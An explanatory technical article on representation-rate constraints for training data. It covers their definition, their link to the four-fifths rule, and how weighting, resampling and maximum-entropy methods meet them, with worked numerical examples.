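# Representation-rate constraints on training data: what they require, how they are enforced and what they cost in accuracy

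## What a representation-rate constraint requires of a dataset

A representation-rate constraint limits how unequal the shares of sensitive groups in a dataset may be. A sensitive group is a set of people who share a value of some attribute, such as sex or race, that a fairness rule refers to. The smallest group must be at least a set fraction of the size of the largest. If that fraction is 0.8, a dataset with 500 men needs at least 400 women.

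People who build predictive models apply such rules because a model fitted mostly to one group may predict badly for another. A well-known case is the Framingham Heart Study, which began in 1948. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, report that its original participants were nearly all white and that the risk coefficients doctors took from it gave inaccurate predictions for other populations. When researchers kept the same risk factors but estimated the coefficients on racially diverse cohorts, the predictions worked about equally well across racial groups. The case shows that it matters who is in the data, but it doesn't show that groups should be equal in size, or that each should be at least 80% as large as any other, which is the kind of condition a representation-rate constraint sets.

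Ideally, researchers would set the group sizes before collecting any data. In their survey *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out that data scientists rarely have that control and mostly work with "found data". So data scientists tend to meet the constraint after collection, by weighting, copying, discarding or inventing records. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces accuracy.

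### Records, classifiers and distributions

The data is usually a table with one record per person. Each record contains features (such as age, weekly working hours and years of experience), a label for a model to predict, and a sensitive attribute. In the Adult income dataset, a standard test case drawn from US census data, the label is whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

A classifier is a rule that predicts a record's label from its features. Its accuracy is the fraction of records it labels correctly, and its group accuracy is the same fraction within one group. Its false negative rate is the fraction of positive records that it labels negative. A group's base rate is the fraction of its records with the positive label. For example, if the positive label means earning over $50,000 and 100 of the 500 women in a table earn that much, the base rate for women is 20%.

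Much of the theory treats a dataset as a probability distribution. If each of N records has probability 1/N, the share of women in the table is the probability of drawing a woman at random. The probabilities can also be unequal, so one definition covers a plain table, a table with weighted records, and a program that generates artificial records.

It also allows a measure of how far a modified dataset has moved from the original. The usual one is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution p and an old one q, it is the sum, over all possible records x, of

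p(x) × log( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as p puts more probability where q has little. Suppose a dataset is 80% men and 20% women, and an analyst shifts it to equal shares without changing the mix of records within either sex. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

### The definition and what it implies for group shares

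Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, define the constraint as follows. Let tau be a number above 0 and at most 1. A distribution p has representation rate tau with respect to a sensitive attribute Z if, for every pair of groups i and j,

p(Z = i) / p(Z = j) ≥ tau

The condition covers each pair of groups in both orders, so whether a dataset meets it depends only on the ratio of the smallest share to the largest. Under the literal definition, a dataset with a ratio of 0.9 also has representation rate 0.8. It is less confusing to call the ratio itself the representation rate and to use tau for the minimum that a constraint sets. At tau = 1, all groups must be the same size.

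Some authors compute a rate for each group instead. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) divide a group's count by the count of the largest group. Their example has 500 patients with a mild form of a condition, 150 with a moderate form and 250 with a severe one, which gives rates of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. Severity is not usually treated as a sensitive attribute, but the arithmetic is the same for any attribute. The representation rate of the whole dataset is the lowest of these rates, 0.3, so a constraint holds exactly when every group's rate is at least tau. At tau = 0.8, with the mild group left at 500, each of the other two groups would need at least 400 patients.

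What does a given tau mean for the shares themselves? Take k groups, and let m be the smallest share. No other group can exceed m/tau. The shares add up to 1, so 1 is at most m + (k − 1)m/tau, and rearranging gives

smallest share ≥ tau / (tau + k − 1)

For the largest share M the argument runs the other way. Each of the remaining groups has at least tau × M, so M + (k − 1) × tau × M is at most 1, and

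largest share ≤ 1 / (1 + (k − 1) × tau)

With two groups and tau = 0.8, the smaller group needs at least 44.4% of the records. In a table of 1,000 people where women are the minority, that means at least 445 women, the figure Shahbazi and colleagues give; 444 women and 556 men would fall just short. With five groups at the same tau, each group's share must be between 16.7% and 23.8%, compared with 20% if all groups were equal.

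For more than two groups, these limits are necessary but not sufficient, so one has to check the ratio between the groups' shares. A five-group dataset could have one group at 16.7% and another at 23.8%, each within its limit, but the ratio between them would be 0.7.

Relaxing tau from 1 to 0.8 keeps the data closer to the original. In the example with 80% men, the KL divergence from the original data is about 0.15 when the share of men is reduced to 55.6%, compared with about 0.22 when it is reduced to half.

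### Group shares and outcome rates

Celis and colleagues also use a measure of outcomes called the statistical rate, which is easy to confuse with the representation rate because the formulas look alike and both use the letter tau. For a chosen label, such as "earns over $50,000", the statistical rate is the fraction with that label in the group where it is least common, divided by the fraction in the group where it is most common. The same calculation works for a classifier, using its predicted labels on test data instead of the recorded ones.

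A dataset can do perfectly on either measure and badly on the other:

| Dataset | Women (with positive label) | Men (with positive label) | Base rates | Representation rate | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 (100) | 500 (250) | 20% and 50% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| B | 100 (40) | 900 (360) | 40% and 40% | 0.11 | 1.00 |

Dataset A meets any representation-rate constraint but fails a statistical-rate constraint at 0.8, and dataset B does the reverse. Fixing one problem does not fix the other. If an analyst discards 800 men at random from B, the groups become equal in size and the base rates stay roughly the same. Discarding people at random from A has little effect on the gap between 20% and 50%, because that gap comes from the labels within each group. Closing it requires treating records differently according to their labels, which changes the link between group and outcome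 that a classifier would otherwise learn. Changing only the group shares leaves that link as it was. So when a method enforces both constraints and accuracy falls, it is not obvious which constraint caused the drop.

The statistical rate also depends on which outcome one picks. In dataset A, 80% of women and 50% of men have the negative label, so the statistical rate is 0.63 for the negative outcome, compared with 0.40 for the positive one. The representation rate avoids this ambiguity because it doesn't use labels.

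The literature's own vocabulary can mislead here. Shahbazi and colleagues use "equal base rate" to mean equal numbers of records per group, and they go on to cite a theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues as showing that certain fairness goals conflict whenever the representation rate is below 1. That looks like a slip. The conflict comes from base rates in the ordinary sense, the frequency of the positive label. Suppose a classifier finds a fraction t of the true positives in each group and wrongly flags a fraction f of the true negatives in each. In a group with base rate b, the share of its positive predictions that are correct is

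t × b / ( t × b + f × (1 − b) )

and the size of the group appears nowhere. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, positive predictions in dataset A are right 67% of the time for women and 89% for men, although the groups are equal in size. In dataset B they are right 84% of the time for both, although there are nine men to every woman. Balancing group counts does not get anyone around the theorem.

### Where the figure of 80% comes from

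Papers on these constraints often set tau at 0.8. Celis and colleagues cite the "80% rule" of US labour law as a popular example of relaxing perfect equality, and add that the right value of tau depends on the application. The 80% rule does not cover the composition of datasets.

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, which are part of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations. Under the rule, federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). A selection rate is the fraction of a group's applicants who get the job. If 900 men and 100 women apply, and the employer hires 90 of the men and 10 of the women, both selection rates are 10% and the employer passes, although the representation rate of the applicant pool is 0.11.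 The legal rule therefore resembles the statistical rate, but its threshold has no bearing on how many women a training set should contain.

Even for selection rates, 0.8 is a rough guide. Under the same paragraph of the guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of candidates atypical. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, complain that computer scientists dropped these qualifications. They write that in court the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of discrimination, and that judges give more weight to significance tests. They also object that the metric common in fairness software compares every group with the majority group, whereas the regulation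 compares them with the group that has the highest selection rate. This last objection does not apply to the definition of Celis and colleagues, which compares every pair of groups.

The commission may soon rescind the rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that final action is tentatively scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that it would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Rescission would not change the mathematics of the constraint, because a tau of 0.8 in a machine-learning paper was always a convention.

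### Other standards: reference populations, minimum counts, intersections

The four-fifths paragraph does refer to group shares in one case. If an employer has kept no records of its selection rates, agencies may draw an inference by comparing a group's share of the people in the job with its share of the relevant labour market. This comparison uses a reference population as the benchmark and doesn't test for equality between groups.

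Borza and colleagues define this idea, proportional representation, precisely. They set a target average for each demographic attribute and measure how far the dataset's averages are from those targets. A smaller distance means a more representative dataset. If the target is 30% male and 70% young, a dataset that is 25% male and 60% young is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 away.

A dataset that matches its population's proportions meets a representation-rate constraint only if the population does. This causes little conflict for men and women in the general public, but a great deal for race. Shahbazi and colleagues quote census figures of about 75% white and 7% Asian for the United States, so a sample with those proportions has a representation rate of about 0.09 at best. An analyst then has to choose between matching the population and balancing the groups, and the choice depends on which people the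 model will have to make accurate predictions about.

Another standard, coverage, sets a minimum count for each group, regardless of the ratio between them. In the patient example, Bhattacharya and colleagues set the minimum at 200, which the severe group meets with 250 records and the moderate group misses with 150. Thresholds vary with the application, and Shahbazi and colleagues mention a rule of thumb of 20 to 50 records per minority group. They also describe the representation rate as the stronger guarantee of the two, but harder to achieve. That holds for large datasets, but a dataset of ten women and ten men has a perfect representation rate with only ten records per group. Using the lower limit on the smallest share, a constraint at tau = 0.8 guarantees 100 records per group once a dataset with two groups has 225 records, or one with five groups has 600. Below those sizes, it guarantees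 less than a coverage minimum of 100 does. Conversely, a table of 100 women and 9,900 men meets that minimum with a representation rate of 0.01.

Both kinds of rule usually apply to one attribute at a time, which leaves a large hole. Here is a dataset of 1,000 people:

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Men | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

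A dataset that is half light-skinned women and half dark-skinned men has a representation rate of 1 by sex and 1 by skin tone, but it contains no dark-skinned women. It would also be at distance zero from a target of 50% women and 50% darker skin. The lack of light-skinned men might make the problem noticeable, but a constraint of 0.8 allows some to be included. With 445 light-skinned women, 445 dark-skinned men and 110 light-skinned men, both rates are still just above 0.8.

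The remedy is to treat each combination of sex and skin tone as a separate group. The table then has four groups, two of them empty, so its representation rate is 0. Balance across the combinations also guarantees balance on each attribute, because if every group of women is at least tau times the size of the matching group of men, the total number of women is at least tau times the total number of men. But a dataset can be balanced on each attribute without being balanced across the combinations, as in the table.

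*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) calls such a gap a "maximal uncovered pattern", meaning a combination of attribute values that has too few records while every broader group directly above it has enough. The paper also writes tau for its threshold, but its tau is a count. Dark-skinned women are such a pattern in the table at any threshold up to 500, since women and dark-skinned people each number 500.

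The number of groups grows quickly when attributes are combined, though. Two sexes, four racial categories and two marital statuses make 16 groups, and at tau = 0.8 each would need at least 5.1% of the records. Some combinations can't exist, such as pregnant men, and a constraint that included them would be impossible to satisfy, so someone has to remove them by hand.

Even finding the gaps can be infeasible. The same paper proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to list all maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time, which means time growing no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Its example is a table with as many yes/no attributes as records, in which each record has a single "yes", each in a different column. With 20 records and a threshold of 11, requiring "no" in any ten columns leaves ten records, which is too few, while requiring it in only nine leaves eleven, which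 is enough. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten columns out of twenty, and each is a separate gap.

### What the constraint leaves open

A representation-rate constraint restricts only group counts, not labels. If clinicians missed a disease in half the women who had it, the labels for those women would be wrong, but the dataset's representation rate would be the same as it would be with correct diagnoses.

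A representation-rate constraint also doesn't require variety within a group. Four hundred copies of one woman's record count as 400 women, and so do 400 synthetic records of women, even implausible ones. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that common data-generating algorithms can produce patients with a high obesity level and a body mass index under 18, which is underweight.

Where a group's records fall can matter more than how many there are. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment, adapted from earlier work by Asudeh and colleagues, in which classifiers labelled points as inside or outside the outline of a cat. The experimenters removed the training points from a patch around one ear. The overall false negative rate stayed under 5%, but it reached 54% inside the patch because the classifiers drew the outline straight across the missing ear. When they instead removed the points from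 a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the overall figure by only about 4%. The example is two-dimensional and doesn't involve people, but the point carries over to groups in a dataset. Two groups of equal size can differ a good deal in whether their records include the borderline cases from which a classifier learns where to draw the line.

Finally, the constraint applies to whatever list of groups it is given. Suppose a dataset has 500 white people, 300 Asian, 150 Hispanic, 40 Black and 10 Native American. Its representation rate is 1 if people are coded as white or non-white, but 0.02 if all five groups are counted separately. Watkins and colleagues criticize two-way coding in fairness metrics for the same reason, since it combines every racial group but one. Finer lists can also hide the absence of a subgroup. The EEOC guidelines count Pacific Islanders as Asian,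 and everyone of Mexican, Cuban or other Spanish origin as Hispanic regardless of race. A dataset can therefore balance those categories perfectly and contain no Pacific Islanders.

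## Meeting the constraint by weighting, copying or discarding records

An analyst can often make a dataset meet a representation-rate constraint without collecting new data, by making the small group's records count for more or the large group's count for less. For example, a table of 1,000 records, with 200 from group A and 800 from group B, has a representation rate of 0.25. If 40 people in group A have the positive label (a base rate of 20%) and 400 in group B do (50%), the statistical rate is 0.4.

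### Group weights

A group's weight is its target share divided by its current share. At tau = 0.8, the shares that just meet the constraint are 4/9 for A and 5/9 for B, so each record in A gets a weight of 0.444/0.2, or 2.22, and each record in B gets 0.556/0.8, or 0.694. At tau = 1, the weights are 2.5 and 0.625. In both cases, the weights of all the records still add up to 1,000.

This weighting technique is older than research on fairness in machine learning. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, wanted to predict wars between pairs of countries, using data in which only 0.34% of pairs were at war. They recommended collecting all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, then weighting each class by its population share divided by its sample share, an estimator they credit to Manski and Lerman (1977). Their weights apply to outcomes, and their tau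 is the fraction of events in the population. Celis and colleagues apply the same idea to sensitive groups as the baseline method for fixing a representation rate.

Group weights don't change the distribution within a group, so A's base rate is still 20%, B's is still 50%, and the statistical rate stays at 0.4. But the overall base rate falls from 44% to about 37% at tau = 0.8, because A, which has the lower base rate, now counts for more.

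### Why equal weights within a group keep the data closest to the original

There are many other ways to meet the constraint. The analyst could, for instance, put all of the extra weight on the oldest members of A. The argument for treating everyone in a group alike comes from the KL divergence. Write q for the original distribution and p for the new one. The probability of a record is the probability of its group times the probability of the record within that group, and substituting this into the definition splits the divergence in two:

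KL(p, q) = Σ p(g) × log( p(g) / q(g) ) + Σ p(g) × KL( p within g, q within g )

Both sums run over the groups g. The first depends only on the old and new shares. The second measures how much the mix of records inside each group has changed. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if that mix is unchanged. So for any new shares, group weights give the closest distribution with those shares, and its divergence from the original is the divergence between the new and old shares.

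Only the groups' shares remain to be chosen. With two groups, the divergence grows as A's share rises above 20%, so the closest permitted distribution gives A the minimum share, 4/9. The divergence is then about 0.15, the same as for the earlier dataset with 80% men, because it depends only on the shares.

Probability theorists know this result as Jeffrey's rule, which revises beliefs when new evidence fixes the probabilities of a set of mutually exclusive events. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020) describes it as finding the closest distribution in KL divergence that meets the new probabilities, and *Maximum Entropy* (2009) derives it by constrained optimization.

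The result also fits measured divergences fairly well. Celis and colleagues used the King and Zeng method to make groups almost equal in size. They reported divergences of 0.08 for sex in the Adult data, and 0.24 for sex and 0.03 for race in a small version of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. The divergences predicted from the group shares alone are about 0.06, 0.24 and 0.02. Sampling noise would roughly account for the small excess, because they measured the divergence on samples of 10,000 records drawn from the weighted data.

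### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make averages less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average. *weightflow* (2026), which describes survey-weighting software, gives the formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, in a form equivalent to

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

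The effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 2.22² + 800 × 0.694²), or about 728, at tau = 0.8. At tau = 1 it is 640.

For group weights, the formula for effective sample size reduces to 1 divided by the sum, over groups, of (new share)² / (number of records). With two groups at equal shares, the effective sample size cannot exceed four times the size of the smaller group. In our table, it would stay below 800 even with a million records from B.

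*balance* (2023), which describes a Python package for weighting samples, notes that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. Here they are related, because positive labels are rarer in A. The effective sample size of 728 also applies to averages over the whole table. Within A every record has the same weight, so an average for A is as precise as it was before weighting, and the same is true for B. A classifier is not an average, so the drop from 1,000 to 728 doesn't translate into any particular loss of accuracy.

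### Discarding and copying records

Undersampling gets the same shares by randomly discarding records from the large group. At tau = 0.8 the analyst keeps all 200 records from A and 250 from B, and at tau = 1 keeps 200 from each. Oversampling keeps all of B and repeats records from A until there are 640 at tau = 0.8 or 800 at tau = 1.

| Method | Tau | Rows from A | Rows from B | Total rows | Effective sample size |
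|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group weights | 0.8 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 728 |
| Undersampling | 0.8 | 200 | 250 | 450 | 450 |
| Oversampling | 0.8 | 640 | 800 | 1,440 | 720 |
| Group weights | 1 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 640 |
| Undersampling | 1 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Oversampling | 1 | 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 640 |

Oversampling is weighting by whole numbers. At tau = 1, each record from A appears four times, the ratio of the weights 2.5 and 0.625, and the effective sample size is the same as with weighting. At tau = 0.8, each record should appear 3.2 times. Since records can only be copied whole, 160 of them appear three times and 40 appear four times, which reduces the effective sample size from 728 under weighting to 720. If the analyst instead draws all 640 rows for A at random with replacement, about eight of the 200 people in A drop out by chance, others appear six or seven times, and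 the effective sample size falls to around 595.

Copies can also mislead whoever evaluates the model. Software will usually treat 1,440 rows as 1,440 different people and understate the uncertainty in its estimates. The analyst should also set aside the test data before making copies. Otherwise the same person can end up in both the training set and the test set, and the measured accuracy will be too high.

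By this measure undersampling is by far the most wasteful method, since it discards the records of at least 550 people. It doesn't necessarily train the worst classifier, because that depends on how the learning algorithm responds to weights and repeated records.

### Reweighing, which leaves group shares alone

A better-known weighting method has a confusingly similar name and a different purpose. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, wanted to remove the association between group and label without altering any labels. In their method, called reweighing, a record with group s and label c gets the weight

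P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

The numerator is the share of records that would have that group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually do. In the example, 20% of records are in A and 44% are positive, so 8.8% of records would be in the cell "A, positive" if group and label were independent. Only 4% are, so each of those 40 records gets a weight of 8.8/4 = 2.2.

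Reweighing can't help meet a representation-rate constraint because it leaves each group's share of the data unchanged. It multiplies the share of each cell, P(s, c), by the weight P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c), which gives P(s) × P(c). Group and label are therefore independent, so every group has the same base rate and the statistical rate is 1. The P(c) terms sum to 1, so adding up P(s) × P(c) over all the labels gives P(s), the original share of group s. In the example, both groups end up with a base rate of 44%, and the representation rate is still 0.25.

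In the experiments of Celis and colleagues, each weighting method also improved only one of the two measures. On the Adult data, reweighing raised the statistical rate from 0.36 to 0.97 but left the representation rate at 0.49, while the King and Zeng weights raised the representation rate to 0.98 but left the statistical rate at 0.36.

This matters in practice because fairness software tends to offer reweighing. The AIF360 toolkit, for example, has a Reweighing function that computes the Kamiran and Calders weights. Running it on a dataset with too few women does not increase their share. Its side effects also differ. In simulations reported in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found that it can increase missed cases in the group with the higher base rate.

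Kamiran and Calders also provide versions for learning algorithms that don't accept weights. Uniform sampling draws records at random within each cell until the cell reaches its target size. In the example, that means 88 positive and 112 negative records from A, and 352 positive and 448 negative records from B. Preferential sampling first trains a model to score how likely each record is to be positive, then duplicates or removes the borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have affected those labels. This changes the mix of records inside each cell, so it alters the original data more than meeting the target shares requires.

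### Setting both rates at once

Celis and colleagues give an algorithm whose weights fix the representation rate and the statistical rate together. It takes two groups, coded 0 and 1, and a value of tau. With A coded 0 and tau = 0.8, it runs as follows:

1. Count the records with each label. There are 440 positive and 560 negative.
2. Count the records in each combination of group and label, and divide the counts for group 0 by tau. A's counts of 40 and 160 become 50 and 200, while B's stay at 400 and 400.
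3. Give each record the total for its label divided by the count for its cell. Positive and negative records in A get 440/50 = 8.8 and 560/200 = 2.8. Those in B get 1.1 and 1.4.
4. Divide every weight by the sum of all the weights, here 1,800, so that they form a probability distribution.

Before that last step, A's records have a total weight of 40 × 8.8 + 160 × 2.8 = 800, and B's have 1,000, so the representation rate is 0.8. Positive records make up 352 of A's 800 and 440 of B's 1,000, or 44% in both cases. The method works for any data without empty cells, because multiplying a cell's weight by its number of records cancels the count and leaves the label total for group 1 and tau times the label total for group 0.

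Set beside the other methods, and rescaled so that the average weight is 1, the algorithm turns out to be a combination of the two:

| Cell | Records | Group weight (tau = 0.8) | Reweighing | Algorithm of Celis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 40 | 2.22 | 2.20 | 4.89 |
| A, negative | 160 | 2.22 | 0.70 | 1.56 |
| B, positive | 400 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| B, negative | 400 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.78 |

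Each weight in the last column is the product of the two before it. Compared with group weights alone, also equalizing the base rates lowers the effective sample size from 728 to about 577 and raises the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.22.

Celis and colleagues prove that the weights in this algorithm make the base rates exactly equal whatever tau is, although they introduce tau as the statistical rate the weights will guarantee. Tau sets the exact representation rate, so a dataset with two equal groups would end up with a representation rate of 0.8, less balanced than it started. The coding of the groups also matters, because group 0 always ends up smaller. If the analyst codes B as 0, A's share rises from 20% to 55.6%. The constraint still holds, but the divergence between the old and new group shares is 0.31, about twice what was necessary.

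### How the weights enter training

Most learning algorithms fit a model by minimizing the total loss, where each record's loss measures how wrong the model's prediction is. With weights, the algorithm multiplies each record's loss by its weight before summing. At tau = 1, a mistake on a record from A then adds four times as much to the total as the same mistake on a record from B. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) sets out this approach for the case where the target shares are those of the population. The weighted loss is then an unbiased estimate of the average loss in that population, but it is noisy if some group's weight is large. Methods that work by counting records, such as decision trees, add up their weights instead.

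Neural networks usually train on small batches of records, and a random batch of 50 has about ten records from A and 40 from B. At tau = 1, the programmer can multiply A's losses by 2.5 and B's by 0.625, or draw 25 records from each group and leave the losses alone. On average, both methods change the model in the same direction, but drawing equal numbers also keeps the number of A records the same in every batch. The software in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trains text classifiers on several data sources and draws every batch evenly across them. Using both methods together is a mistake because it corrects for the imbalance twice and gives A 80% of the total weight.

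The scale of the weights can matter as well as their ratio, because many algorithms add a penalty for complicated models to the total loss. If the weights sum to 1, as they do at the end of the algorithm above, the penalty may outweigh the loss from the data, so it is safer to rescale them to sum to the number of records. Weighting also affects standard errors. King and Zeng warn that the usual ones for a weighted logistic regression are severely biased, and they provide a correction.

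### More groups, extreme weights and missing information

With more than two groups, tau = 1 is still simple because each group's weight is inversely proportional to its size. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) uses such weights as a baseline. When tau is below 1, many sets of shares meet the constraint, so the analyst has to choose one. To get the set closest to the original shares in KL divergence, the analyst lowers the largest shares to a common ceiling, raises the smallest to a floor of tau times that ceiling, and scales any in between by a single factor. For groups of 500, 300 and 200 records at tau = 0.8, the resulting shares are 38.2%, 31.2% and 30.6%.

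If there are several sensitive attributes, the analyst can again treat each combination as a group. Celis and colleagues say their method would need further ideas to handle the attributes independently. When only group shares are constrained, the analyst can use raking, a standard technique in survey statistics that adjusts the weights to fit one attribute, then the next, and repeats until all of them fit.

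When a dataset has many groups, some are usually very small, and their records need very large weights. The earlier dataset has 500 white people, 300 Asian, 150 Hispanic, 40 Black and 10 Native American. At tau = 1, each Native American record has a weight of 20, and the effective sample size drops from 1,000 to about 182. A single wrong label among those ten people shifts the weighted base rate of the whole dataset by two percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point without weighting. Capping the weights at 5 raises the effective sample size to about 418 but lowers the representation rate to 0.25. Achieving both a high representation rate and a large effective sample size would require more data on Native Americans.

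Empty cells are worse, because there are no records to weight. If a group has no records, the representation rate stays at 0. If a group has records but none with the positive label, group weights still work, but reweighing and the algorithm of Celis and colleagues involve dividing by zero. If software skips the empty cell, reweighing no longer preserves group shares. For example, if nobody in A had a positive label, A would lose the weight meant for its positives, and the representation rate would fall from 0.25 to 0.15.

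All of these methods require a group label for every training record, but not for the people the model later makes predictions about. Celis and colleagues consider it an advantage not to need labels for predictions where the law forbids using group membership in decisions. If some training records lack labels, the analyst can drop them and satisfy the constraint on the rest, but people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who do.

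Guessing missing group labels can leave the true groups far from balanced when one is much smaller. If the guesses are right for 90% of people in each group of the 1,000-record table, 260 people are labelled A, but 80 of them belong to B. Weights that perfectly balance the guessed groups would then give the true groups a representation rate of only 0.56.

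## Meeting the constraint by learning a new distribution and sampling from it

Reweighting can't add records to an empty group, such as the dark-skinned women missing from the earlier table of 500 light-skinned women and 500 dark-skinned men. The alternative is to learn a probability distribution over all possible records, including combinations of attributes that nobody in the data has, and to draw artificial records from it. Getting the group shares right this way is fairly easy, but it is harder to decide how the artificial records' other attributes should be distributed.

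### The maximum-entropy method

Celis and colleagues treat a record as a list of d yes/no attributes, so there are 2^d possible records. An attribute with several values becomes several yes/no attributes, and the analyst divides continuous attributes such as age into ranges. The method takes a prior distribution q and a list of target averages as input.

The prior is a mixture:

q = C × uniform + (1 − C) × weighted data

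The uniform part gives every possible record the same probability, 1/2^d. The weighted part uses the weights from their algorithm in the previous section, which equalize the base rates. C lies between 0 and 1. They set it to 0.5 in their main experiments and call the choice arbitrary. Any C above 0 gives every combination of attributes some probability. If the weighted part is the table above, C = 0.5 gives dark-skinned women and light-skinned men 12.5% each, and the two groups in the table 37.5% each.

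The second input, a vector θ, holds a target average for each attribute. The average of a yes/no attribute is the share of records with a "yes", so a target of 1/2 for sex makes the sexes equal in number. For a weaker constraint, the target for the larger group can be anything from 1/2 to 1/(1 + tau), which is 55.6% at tau = 0.8. For the other attributes, Celis and colleagues use the averages in either the original or the weighted data.

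The task is then to find the distribution p that has these averages and is otherwise as close as possible to the prior:

maximize Σ p(x) × log( q(x) / p(x) ), subject to Σ p(x) × x = θ and Σ p(x) = 1

The quantity to maximize is the KL divergence of p from q with its sign reversed. This version of the problem, called the primal, has one unknown for every possible record. The larger of the two COMPAS datasets in their experiments has about 140 billion possible records, which is far too many unknowns. Fortunately, the solution always has the same form:

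p*(x) = q(x) × exp(λ · x) / Σ q(y) × exp(λ · y)

Here λ contains one number per attribute, and λ · x is the sum of those numbers over the attributes for which record x has a "yes". Each "yes" therefore multiplies a record's probability by a fixed factor, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find λ, one solves the dual problem:

minimize log Σ q(x) × exp( λ · (x − θ) )

The dual is convex and has d unknowns instead of 2^d. Its slope in each direction is the gap between an attribute's current average and its target, so every average meets its target at the minimum. Group weights are a special case. With C = 0, unweighted data and a target for the sensitive attribute alone, the formula multiplies the weight of every record in a group by the same factor.

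The earlier example of 1,000 records, with 40 positives among 200 people in group A and 400 among 800 in group B, is small enough to solve by hand. At tau = 1, the weighted part of the prior puts 22% of the probability on positive records in each group and 28% on negative ones. Mixing in the uniform part at C = 0.5 changes these figures to 23.5% and 26.5%. The two groups already have equal probability, so the λ for group membership is 0. The positive label has 47% of the probability and a target of 44%, so its λ is about −0.12, which multiplies the probability of each positive record by 0.89. After rescaling, each group again has 22% of the probability on positive records and 28% on negative ones.

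### Why the computation is feasible

The dual has few unknowns, but the sum inside it still runs over all 2^d records. Celis and colleagues get around this by splitting the sum in two. The weighted part of the prior is zero outside the data, so it contributes at most one term per record in the dataset. The uniform part covers everything, but it factors into a product:

Σ exp(λ · x) = (1 + exp(λ₁)) × (1 + exp(λ₂)) × … × (1 + exp(λ_d))

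With 37 yes/no attributes, 37 factors replace about 137 billion terms. The slopes split in the same way.

The search also needs a bound on the length of the optimal λ. If every target is at least η away from 0 and 1, the argument of Celis and colleagues shows that this length is at most (d × ln 2 + ln(1/C)) / η. They state a slightly smaller bound, (d/η) × log(1/C), which can't be right at C = 1 because it would force λ to be zero whatever the targets. The error is harmless because both expressions are polynomial in d. They combine the bound with the fast sums to prove that an algorithm can get within any ε of the minimum in time polynomial in d, 1/η, 1/ε and the size of the input.

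Sampling uses the same technique. The program computes the probability that the first attribute is a "yes" and draws its value at random with that probability. It then does the same for each remaining attribute, conditioning on the values already drawn, until all d attributes are set. Celis and colleagues fitted the distribution in 10 seconds on Adult and 40 seconds on the large COMPAS dataset. An earlier optimization method by Calmon and colleagues, which has a variable for every possible record, took 62 seconds on Adult and was infeasible on large COMPAS.

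Imposing the target averages brings the distribution much closer to the original data. On Adult, the prior alone had a KL divergence of 1.23 from that data, and adding the averages reduced it to 0.24.

Random draws don't exactly reproduce the distribution's group shares. In 10,000 draws from a distribution with two equal groups, chance alone typically lowers the representation rate to about 0.98, and Celis and colleagues measured rates of 0.97 to 0.99. If an analyst sets the target rate at exactly 0.8 when tau = 0.8, the sample will miss the constraint about half the time. The simple fix is to decide in advance how many records to draw from each group.

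### The guarantee for outcomes

The representation rate of p* follows directly from the target for the sensitive attribute. The statistical rate is less certain, because the prior roughly equalizes the outcomes and the target averages may then disturb them. Theorem 4.5 of Celis and colleagues limits the damage. For each group, take the probability that a record belongs to the group and has the chosen label, and see how much it differs between q and p*. Let δ be the largest of these differences. If the target for the sensitive attribute is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + tau), the statistical rate of p* is at least

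tau' = tau − 4δ × (1 + tau) / (C + 4δ)

This guarantee can be weak. At tau = 1 and C = 0.5, the guaranteed rate reaches zero when δ is 0.125. For sex in the small COMPAS dataset, Celis and colleagues calculated a guaranteed rate of 0.85 (a δ of about 0.01) and observed 0.98. For Adult, they calculated 0.23 (a δ of about 0.08) and observed 0.97.

The gap arises because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the label becomes more common in one group and less common in the other. In the example with groups A and B, the share of positive records fell from 23.5% to 22% in both groups. That gives a δ of 0.015 and a guarantee of 0.79, but the statistical rate is exactly 1 because the share is still equal in the two groups. Something similar probably happened on Adult. The uniform half of its prior has 50% positive labels, against about a quarter in the real data, so the target average lowers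 the share of positive labels in both groups.

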